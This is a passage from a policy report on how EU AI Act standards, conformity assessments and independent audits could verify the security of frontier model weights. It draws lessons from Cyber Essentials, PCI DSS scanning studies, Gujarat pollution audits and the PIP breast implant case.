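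A standard requested in early 2027 could easily take until 2030 to finish, and the SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Some measures that are experimental when drafting starts may be accepted practice when it ends. But companies can't add shielded buildings or special chips at short notice, so the standard could require preparation before it requires the finished defence. For instance, an auditor could check whether a new data centre has a separate area that the provider could isolate completely within six months.

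No definition will help with defences that don't exist yet. If the standard can't offer a credible test of security against the most determined states, Annex ZA should state that the standard doesn't cover this part of the duty. Providers of the most dangerous models would then have no presumption of conformity on the point that probably worries them most, and would have to convince the AI Office themselves. They would understandably object to paying for a standard that leaves this open. Claiming coverage anyway would be worse, because the AI Office would have to presume that a provider could keep out the most capable intelligence services when nobody had shown that any company could.

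## Who would check the controls

A standard describes what a company should do, the presumption of conformity affects who has to prove whether the company complied, and in an audit someone checks what the company did. The Commission can bring the presumption into effect by citing a standard, even if no one ever carries out an audit. For some high-risk systems, citation also lets the provider skip an outside check it would otherwise need.

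### The routes for high-risk systems

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. For every Annex III use except biometrics, the provider does this alone, in a procedure called internal control. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The vendor of the CV-ranking tool verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It then examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements and checks that it developed the tool as the documentation describes.

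Nobody outside the company examines the tool at any stage of the procedure. If the company's poisoning test was poor, the person who should notice may be a close colleague of the person who ran it. A national authority can investigate once the tool is on sale, but the procedure doesn't alert it to the poor test.

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that internal control is also a one-time check, with no later surveillance of the quality management system. Only a substantial modification of the tool triggers a new assessment. All four authors work for Germany's accreditation body, which approves outside assessors, so they may favour outside assessment, but they describe the procedure correctly.

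Vendors of biometric systems may choose internal control, which means assessing their own conformity, only if they have fully applied the harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside assessor appointed by a national authority. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and returns for surveillance audits. If the vendor's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it has to run its own. Citing the missing AI standards in the Official Journal could therefore lead to fewer outside checks on these vendors.

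AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, goes through the procedure in the product's own law. The original AI Act added checks of the AI's technical documentation to that procedure, but not of the provider's quality management system. Jacobs and colleagues criticised this gap and also the Commission's 2025 proposal, which would have added the quality management check but dropped the documentation check. The European Union's final regulation of July 2026 requires both checks, as well as surveillance afterwards.

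Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it applies harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The draft standard prEN 18282 could leave this condition unmet because it excludes conventional security, which Article 15 arguably includes. On a strict reading, a manufacturer could apply every AI standard and still need the notified body. The drafters probably didn't intend this, but it would be good for security.

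| What the provider sells | Who checks it before sale | Effect of citing the AI standards on who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment tools and other Annex III systems, except biometrics | The provider | None |
| Biometric systems | A notified body | A provider that fully applies the standards may check its own system |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever the product's own law names, usually a notified body | Some manufacturers may check their own products, if the standards cover every requirement |
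| General-purpose models | Nobody has to | None |

### What the conformity assessment standard would add

The Commission's request includes a standard on conformity assessment, which JTC 21 is drafting as prEN 18285. JTC 21 had adopted the project by September 2024, according to ETUC (2024). That December, CEN-CENELEC published a technical report that reviews existing assessment methods but sets no requirements.

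According to DIN's *AI Conformity assessment framework*, the draft specifies procedures for both internal control and assessment by a notified body. These procedures could be useful, because the Act describes internal control in a few lines. It requires the CV vendor to examine its documentation but doesn't specify who should do so, how thoroughly, or what to do about a failed test. A good standard might require an assessor who didn't build the tool.

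The draft's intended readers seem to have changed from outsiders who assess AI systems to the providers of those systems. The scope in StandICT.eu's *AI Conformity assessment framework (prEN 18285)* is aimed mainly at organisations that develop and run certification schemes. DIN's version is for providers that are preparing for an assessment or conducting one, and it is probably the newer of the two because it refers to specific annexes of the Act.

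Portail Qualité still listed prEN 18285 as under development in July 2026, and DIN's page shows no enquiry dates, so it appears to be well behind the cybersecurity draft. It may also never bring a presumption of conformity, because the European Commission allows CEN and CENELEC to deliver another type of document for this item instead of a harmonised standard. In any case, Article 43 determines who does the checking, and a standard can't change that.

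### General-purpose models have no assessment procedure

Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* reproduces the Act's definition of conformity assessment, which covers only the requirements for high-risk AI systems. Chapter V, which contains the duties for general-purpose models, has no equivalent of Article 43. Providers of these models don't have to hire a notified body or follow a set procedure for assessing their own compliance.

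If the Commission cited a security standard for these models, a provider could simply tell the AI Office that it follows the standard. The Office would then have to decide whether to check that claim. It can request documents and information under Article 91. If these are insufficient, or if it is investigating systemic risks, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, either itself or through independent experts.

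The Office is not required to use these powers, and it may have little reason to use them on a provider whose paperwork looks good. Even if a provider sent the Office an honest list of everyone with permission to copy its model's weights, the Office wouldn't learn about a forgotten copy on an old server unless someone searched the network.

The 2026 amendments gave the Office stronger powers over AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Officials can enter the company's premises, copy records, question staff and appoint outside auditors. But the duty to protect the weights applies to the model, so these powers don't directly cover that duty. The powers also apply only to premises in the EU, and the largest American providers presumably keep most of their servers elsewhere. The Office may use what it finds for any purpose under the Act, so inspecting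 a chatbot might produce evidence about the weights, but the Office couldn't rely on this for a security audit.

### What a standard would need to produce audits

At least five things are missing: a reason for providers to undergo an audit, qualified assessors, access to secret systems, a rule on who pays for the audit, and a rule on who publishes the results.

Amending Chapter V would be the most reliable way to ensure audits. Legislators could require an outside security assessment before a provider releases a model and every year afterwards. This would be slow, and the EU has only just finished amending the Act. A voluntary certification scheme wouldn't need an amendment, but would have little effect unless customers, insurers or governments insisted on a certificate. A middle option is to use the Code of Practice, which already makes outside evaluation of models the default for signatories.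 The Commission could seek the same for security reviews.

Assessors would need accreditation, meaning a public body confirms that they are competent and impartial. The choice of accreditation standard matters because protecting weights involves both technology and organisation. Jacobs and colleagues explain that accreditation for auditing management systems doesn't by itself show that a body can assess technical systems, and that inspection bodies aren't competent to assess quality management. The closest fit is probably EN ISO/IEC 17065, which covers bodies that certify products and services. European accreditation bodies already prefer it for notified bodies assessing AI systems under the Act's own procedure.

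Finding people to check the controls may be harder than choosing the standard. Few people have defended a network against a foreign intelligence service, and many of them probably work for governments or for the AI companies themselves.

An assessor would also need enough access to run the tests that an auditable control requires, such as trying to copy a decoy file. This access creates a security risk, because an assessor who has spent a month testing a provider's defences knows where they are weakest, and one with several clients knows this about several providers. Spies might find an assessor's laptop an easier target than a provider's servers. The rules would therefore have to cover background checks, work on the provider's own equipment, and which notes may leave the building.

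The provider usually chooses and pays the notified body, which gives the body a reason to be lenient. The 2026 amendments contain a better arrangement for high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises and that need outside assessment. The Commission entrusts the assessment to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The provider still pays, but the Commission can take the work away from a body that does it badly. Legislators could extend this arrangement to security audits of general-purpose models with few changes.

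Publishing the full report would help attackers, but outsiders would learn very little from a bare certificate. As a compromise, the assessor could publish a verdict on each requirement, the date, the systems she examined, and a note of anything the provider had made her remove. The AI Office would get the full report.

### Outside checks that exist or are planned

Anthropic went furthest among these companies in October 2026. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR, the non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. The team has six members and uses company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings without a veto from Anthropic, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026),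 but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive material.

METR's work could include security, though that isn't its focus. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described the role of such evaluators as checking that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess alignment. That role would cover commitments on protecting model weights, but METR would be checking Anthropic against its own promises rather than a test set by someone else.

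METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how the redactions work in practice, although it covers how much AI speeds up the company's own research, not security. METR could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This right is valuable because readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

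*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The last objection seems the strongest. METR may well find problems that a regulator would miss, but a company that can end an arrangement is most likely to do so when the findings become embarrassing. Staff numbers would also matter for security, since six people could hardly test every network and building while doing their other work.

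OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. The four organisations are known mainly for studying how models behave and what happens inside them. None specialises in protecting networks or data centres, so the agreements seem unlikely to involve much testing of how well OpenAI guards its weights. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

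Unlike the voluntary arrangements, Illinois's new law makes audits a legal duty. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first in the United States to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Similar laws in California and New York rely on safety frameworks that developers write and publish, so the Illinois auditors will presumably check each company against its own framework. California requires these frameworks to describe how a developer secures unreleased weights. If Illinois frameworks do the same, the audits will cover security, but a company with a modest framework could pass easily.

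| Arrangement | Is security in scope? | Criteria | Who controls publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Possibly, as part of checking commitments | Anthropic's commitments and METR's own judgement | METR, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Depends on the agreed scopes, but probably not the focus | Depends on each agreement | The assessors, but OpenAI can redact and request delays |
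| Illinois audits from 2028 | Probably, if the company's framework covers it | Presumably the company's own framework | Unclear |

None of these arrangements appears to measure security against criteria set by anyone other than the company. A European standard could supply such criteria, which would make redacted reports more useful. Readers learn almost nothing when an auditor calls a provider's security "appropriate" and the provider removes her evidence. They would learn something specific if she wrote that the provider met a published requirement to block five attempts to copy a decoy and raise an alarm within five minutes, even if she didn't reveal how the alarm works.

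The AI Office could use the Illinois audits before the EU has any of its own. Article 91 lets it request additional information it needs to assess compliance, which should include an audit report on how a provider protects its weights. From 2028 it could ask every provider covered by both laws for the full report, and perhaps learn which European requirements would be realistic.

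## What audits against existing security standards have achieved

AI security standards are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. Standards for small businesses, payment cards, tax records and power grids have a longer but mixed record. Simple, specific controls seem to stop many common attacks, but a certificate is often weak evidence that a company has those controls. The clearest evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from pollution inspections in India.

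### Do basic controls stop attacks?

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations against common attacks from the internet. Its controls cover firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and software updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body reviews its answers. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of its systems. According to Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, 31,294 organisations held a certificate in February 2024. Of these, 9,905 had reached the higher level, so about two thirds had been certified without an assessor testing their systems.

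*Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) examined whether the five controls work if a firm applies them properly. The team drew 200 software and hardware vulnerabilities at random from the 10,488 in a public database for the two years before 2015. They then studied the networks of a finance company, a specialist scientific firm, a web developer and a hotel to work out which vulnerabilities applied to each. Two researchers independently judged whether the controls would stop an attacker from exploiting those vulnerabilities.

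Of the 200 vulnerabilities, 137 applied to at least one firm. The controls fully dealt with 95 of these (69%), partly dealt with 40 (29%) and did nothing about two. Software updates contributed most, and the results were similar across the four firms. But 38 of the 40 partial cases depended on a supplier releasing a fix, so even a firm that installs every update immediately would be exposed until the fix was released.

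This is good evidence of what the controls could achieve, but not of what they achieve in practice. The researchers didn't carry out any attacks, four firms are a small sample, and the results assume that a firm follows the guidelines almost perfectly. The researchers also left out insiders, phishing and targeted attacks.

The government's evaluation overstates the findings. It cites an earlier report by the same team to claim that the controls stop up to 99% of vulnerabilities exploitable from the internet. In the 2019 paper, the share is close to 99% only if the partial cases count as successes. The evaluation also describes that paper as a study of 20 firms, but the team surveyed 20 and assessed only four.

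*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) used 45 incident reports from a company that manages security for other organisations to examine whether the controls could have prevented the breaches. It concluded that the controls help most against an attacker's first steps, and that organisations need other measures, such as backups and monitoring, once an attacker is inside.

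*Mind the security gap*, a research project on the scheme, notes that attackers have compromised prominent UK organisations that held the certificate at the time. The scheme never promised to stop every attack, so a few such cases don't show that it has failed. To learn from them, we would need to know whether the attacker got past the controls or the organisation lacked controls it had certified.

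### Why certified firms have fewer insurance claims

The NCSC, the UK's national cybersecurity agency, reported that organisations with Cyber Essentials certification were 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than those without it. The figure came from the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* quotes the cybersecurity minister using the figure to argue that the scheme was working.

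The figure may partly reflect which firms get certified, a problem researchers call selection. Firms that take security seriously are probably more likely to apply for a certificate, and would have had fewer breaches even without one.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are 2,000 careful firms, of which 1% make a claim each year, and 8,000 careless ones, of which 10% do. Suppose also that the certificate does not change a firm's security, but careful firms are much more likely to get one.

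| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Claims per year | Share that claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 900 | 100 | 19 | 1.9% |
| Not certified | 1,100 | 7,900 | 801 | 8.9% |

In this example, certified firms are 79% less likely to make a claim, even though the certificate had no effect. Reaching the insurance figure of 92% would take an even larger difference between the two groups, so the example doesn't prove that Cyber Essentials is useless. But the insurance figure alone is not enough to separate the effect of the controls from the effect of which firms apply.

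Selection effects could be large, since fewer than 1% of eligible organisations had a certificate. The scheme had certified about 31% of large UK businesses but only 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff. The type of insurance could also matter, because a firm that received its policy free with a certificate may forget that it has one, while a firm that bought insurance may have expected trouble.

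However, many organisations apply because a customer or a government contract requires it, not because they care more about security. This should make applicants less skewed towards careful firms, though firms with government contracts may differ from the rest in other ways.

Pye Tait Consulting's evaluation couldn't settle the question because it didn't measure breaches. The firm considered attacks too rare, and organisations too reluctant to report them, for a useful count. Instead, it surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never had a certificate. Of the certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, which is encouraging but is weaker evidence of actual protection than of confidence.

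The survey has a selection problem. Invitations to certificate holders went out largely through the scheme's operator and the companies that certify them, and some of those companies may not have passed them on. For the other group, interviewers phoned 8,845 organisations to get 491 responses. The survey didn't match the two groups in detail, and its report acknowledges that certificate holders may have been more inclined to be secure in the first place. Holders rated their concern about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among the others, but this could be because certification made them more concerned or because more concerned organisations sought certification.

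A better study would offer free certification and help with the controls to a random half of, say, 4,000 interested firms, then count breaches in both halves for two years. Even comparing the same firms before and after certification would help. The evaluators considered that option but chose a comparison group because it was quicker.

The evidence that ISO/IEC 27001 certification prevents breaches is even weaker. Much of the research on the standard that Such and colleagues review is about whether smaller firms can apply it. One study of medium-sized companies found that they could not meet many of its requirements, and another lists cost, complexity and a lack of skilled staff among the barriers. Certified firms probably have larger security budgets than uncertified ones, so a simple comparison of their breach rates would overstate the effect of certification.

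Selection could also make ISO/IEC 27001 look worse than it is. A payroll company might seek a certificate because it holds data that criminals want, and might suffer more attacks than an uncertified bakery for the same reason. A researcher would have to compare it with uncertified payroll companies and check which parts of the business the certificate covered.

### Does a certificate mean that the company complies?

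Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard require anyone who handles card data to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Most online shops show that they comply by filling in a questionnaire and paying a scanning company to test their website remotely every quarter. Only merchants with more than about a million transactions a year may need an on-site audit.

In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) built a fake online shop with 35 security flaws to test how strict the scanning companies are. A remote scanner could find 29 of them, and under the rules a shop must fix 26 of those to pass. The researchers ordered scans from six services, fixed only what each one insisted on, and recorded which flaws were left when the shop passed.

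All six services certified the shop with serious flaws. The strictest found 21 of the 29 and passed the shop with seven still in place. The most lenient found seven and passed it with about 25 still in place. None noticed that the shop sent passwords over an unencrypted connection or that an attacker could type database commands into its login forms.

Some of the flaws were hard to find remotely, and general-purpose website scanners also missed most of them. It is more troubling that four of the six services passed the shop even though anyone on the internet could reach the database, which should have meant an automatic fail. All six had detected this flaw, so a better scanner wouldn't have helped.

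The sample was small. Two of the six services weren't on the card industry's list of approved scanners, and two of the approved ones shared the same technology. The team also couldn't test on-site audits, which might be stricter.

The researchers then checked 1,203 real shops with a tool that looked for 17 of the flaws without disrupting the sites. Of these shops, 1,031 (86%) had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. The researchers assumed that most of the shops had passed a scan, because banks require it, but didn't confirm this for each shop. The most common of the disqualifying flaws was a missing check on program code loaded from other websites, which takes an attacker some effort to exploit. More serious problems were rarer: 14% of the shops didn't redirect visitors to an encrypted connection, and 5% left a database port open to the internet.

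The questionnaires are even harder to check. Rahaman and colleagues went through the 340 questions in the longest version and found that a scanner could verify the answers to only 31, so the bank has to trust the merchant for most of the rest.

An American case shows how misplaced trust in a company's self-assessment can be. The defence contractor MORSECORP had to score itself against 110 security requirements, on a scale from −203 to 110. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142, but the company didn't correct the figure until June 2023, after receiving a government subpoena. In March 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that the company would pay $4.6 million to settle the matter.

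The contractor and the consultant scored the same requirements, and their results differed by 246 points. A detailed standard doesn't guarantee an accurate self-assessment, but it let the consultant find the error by checking the same list. If MORSECORP had only promised "strong security", the consultant could have disagreed but could hardly have shown that the promise was false. Vendors of CV-ranking tools will also assess themselves under the AI Act, so an authority would need to be able to repeat their tests.

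### Does full compliance leave holes?

A company can follow every requirement of a security standard and still be insecure if the requirements are poor. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for such requirements in three American standards. Six researchers, averaging 14 years of security experience, divided up the standards and read them line by line, assuming that an organisation did exactly what the text required. They recorded a problem only if everyone who had reviewed that standard agreed on it.

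The auditors found 148 problems and rated 28 high or extremely high risk. To check their judgement, they showed 49 of the problems to four outside experts who worked with the standards, including a co-author of the power grid rules. The experts confirmed 36 from their own experience, called ten plausible and rejected three.

| Standard | Individual controls | Problems found | Experts' verdict on a sample |
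|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 (tax records) | 309 | 81 | 17 confirmed, 1 plausible, 2 rejected |
| PCI DSS (payment cards) | 851 | 46 | 18 confirmed, 2 plausible |
| NERC CIP 007-6 (power grid) | 79 | 21 | 1 confirmed, 7 plausible, 1 rejected |

The confirmation rate differed widely between the standards. The power grid expert had seen only one of the nine problems in practice. He explained that the document belongs to a larger set of rules, other parts of which help to protect the same systems. Stevens and colleagues had deliberately read it without those other parts, so they may have overestimated the danger. The sample also favoured the most serious problems, so the experts might not have confirmed the same share of all 148.

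The researchers classified 100 of the 148 problems as either ambiguous wording or processes described in too little detail. For example, PCI DSS required companies to correct flaws found in a penetration test but set no deadline. A professional assessor told the researchers that companies often put off the repairs, then assign one or two people to finish them 30 to 40 days before an inspection. A company could therefore pass every inspection and still be vulnerable for most of the year.

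Other requirements gave companies a reason to do less. Under two clauses of PCI DSS, an assessor made extra checks only if a company used certain optional safeguards, such as automated monitoring, so a company could avoid those checks by not using the safeguards. On the power grid, the expert warned that fines of up to $1 million a day for flaws that companies had reported themselves discouraged them from looking for flaws.

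PCI DSS was also too narrow in scope. It applied only to the part of a network that held card data, so a company could pass with no security on neighbouring systems, which an attacker might use as a way in. The draft standard prEN 18282 has a similar gap because it leaves out the ordinary servers around an AI system. The card industry had already closed its gap in the draft of the next version, which shows that committees can correct such mistakes. The American tax authority, by contrast, sent only automatic replies when the researchers tried to contact it nine times over three months.

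The worry about checkbox compliance seems justified here, since all four experts had seen auditors use these documents as line-by-line checklists. This doesn't necessarily mean standards should be less specific, because most of the problems arose from text that specified too little, and an auditor with a checklist can't enforce a deadline that isn't on it. But outdated detail can also do harm. The tax standard still required people to change their passwords regularly, which tends to make them write the new ones down near their desks.

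Compliance takes a lot of time that security staff could spend on other work. New York City's compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for one audit of a network with around 150 users. That time may be well spent if the preparation fixes real weaknesses, but if it mostly produces documents, the audit has probably made the network less secure.

### What happens when the auditor has no reason to please

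From 1996, high-polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed qualifications, couldn't audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

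- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Among the factories that kept the old system, auditors reported only 7% as above the legal limit for dust and soot from boilers, but the independent engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would look compliant without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

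Many auditors may not have measured anything. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. The new system set a fixed fee that averaged 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and comparing each firm's audits under one system with its own audits under the other gave similar results, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors. The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The researchers who ran the study belong to J-PAL, a research network.

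This is stronger evidence than any of the security studies, because factories were randomly assigned to the new system. It also measures the harm that the audits were supposed to reduce, not just what the auditors reported. The main weakness is that the researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Assigning auditors at random might achieve little if factories could still bribe them and nobody repeated their measurements. Gujarat has required random assignment of auditors across the state since 2015.

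The results may not transfer directly to security. A second engineer can check a chimney measurement by repeating it a few days later and comparing the two numbers, but a second auditor can check a security audit this way only if the standard defines a repeatable test, such as trying to copy a decoy file.

Gujarat's regulator was also willing to punish factories. In the year before the experiment, it cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories in the sample at least once. The dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, reduced their pollution most. Honest audits of AI companies would presumably achieve less if the regulator rarely acted on them.

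### The breast implants that passed

The EU's own system of outside assessment failed in the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. Several hundred thousand women worldwide received PIP implants, and many later had them removed. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

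PIP had hired the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's quality system and visited its premises eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. In those ten years TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. The purchase records might have revealed the fraud, since PIP was buying far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

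A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice as *Schmitt* (C-219/15). In 2017 the Court held that the law at the time gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once there was evidence that a product might not comply. But a body was unlikely to find such evidence if it checked only what the manufacturer showed it.

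The EU has since tightened the rules for medical devices. Notified bodies must now visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of its products. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body.

PIP committed deliberate fraud and hid barrels from inspectors, which most companies don't do. But the same weakness matters for honest companies, because an auditor who sees only what an AI provider shows her will miss a forgotten copy of the weights as easily as a hidden one.

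### What the more reliable schemes had in common

| Scheme | Who chose and paid the checker? | Did anyone check the checker? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | Rarely | 29% of readings falsely showed compliance |
| Gujarat, new system | Random assignment, paid from a central fund | Independent engineers repeated 20% of the measurements | About 80% fewer false reports, and less pollution |
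| Payment card scans | The shop | The card industry tested approved scanners on trial websites | Six out of six services certified a flawed shop |
| PIP implants | The manufacturer | Not effectively | The fraud continued for years |

The strongest pattern is that someone repeated the checker's work on real cases, without warning. The card industry tests its approved scanning companies, but they know when they are being tested, so a company can do well on the test and still be lenient with paying customers. Rahaman and colleagues posed as an ordinary customer, which effectively made their check unannounced, like that of the independent engineers in Gujarat.

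Independence from the client probably matters almost as much. The scanning services had a commercial reason to pass the shop with the open database, because a merchant that fails can take its business elsewhere. But only the Gujarat study tested this experimentally, and it changed both how auditors were paid and the repeat measurements, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

The other features are specific controls and real consequences. Cyber Essentials has a short list of concrete measures, which is probably why researchers could test them against known vulnerabilities. A requirement to manage risks appropriately would be much harder to test this way. An accurate audit changes behaviour only if the company expects someone to act on a bad result.

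These features matter for writing a standard for general-purpose models and for auditing against it. A standards committee can define a repeatable test but has no power to make a regulator pay for a second auditor to run it.

### How far this applies to state attackers

The evidence on controls is a poor guide to protecting a frontier model's weights from an intelligence service. According to the government's own evaluation, Cyber Essentials doesn't address advanced, targeted attacks. Software updates, the most useful control in the study by Such and colleagues, don't help against a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

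How well a company's controls protect it depends on the attacker's persistence as well as skill. Suppose a company has ten possible ways in, and its controls have an independent 90% chance of blocking each one. A criminal who tries one at random and then moves on to another company succeeds 10% of the time. An intelligence service that tries all ten finds at least one open with a probability of 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%.

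Basic controls are still worth having, because a state has no reason to use an expensive secret method if a shared password would work. They also reduce routine incidents, which leaves defenders more time to notice unusual ones. But a high success rate against common attacks shouldn't count as evidence that a provider has reached RAND's SL4 or SL5, the levels meant to withstand attacks by states.

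Better statistics will not fill this gap soon either. Tens of thousands of firms have a Cyber Essentials certificate, so researchers could in principle compare their breaches with those of similar firms. The same comparison is unlikely to work for frontier models, because only a handful of companies train them, thefts of weights should be rare, and a competent spy would try to leave no trace. Ten years without a known theft might mean that the controls worked, that nobody tried to steal the weights, or that a theft went undetected.

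The findings about auditors should carry over better, because an auditor who wants to keep a client has the same reason to be lenient whoever the attacker is. If anything, the temptation is greater with state attackers, since a lenient auditor is less likely to be exposed by a visible breach. Repeat tests by a second team would therefore be especially useful for frontier models, though so few people are qualified that the second team may well know the first.
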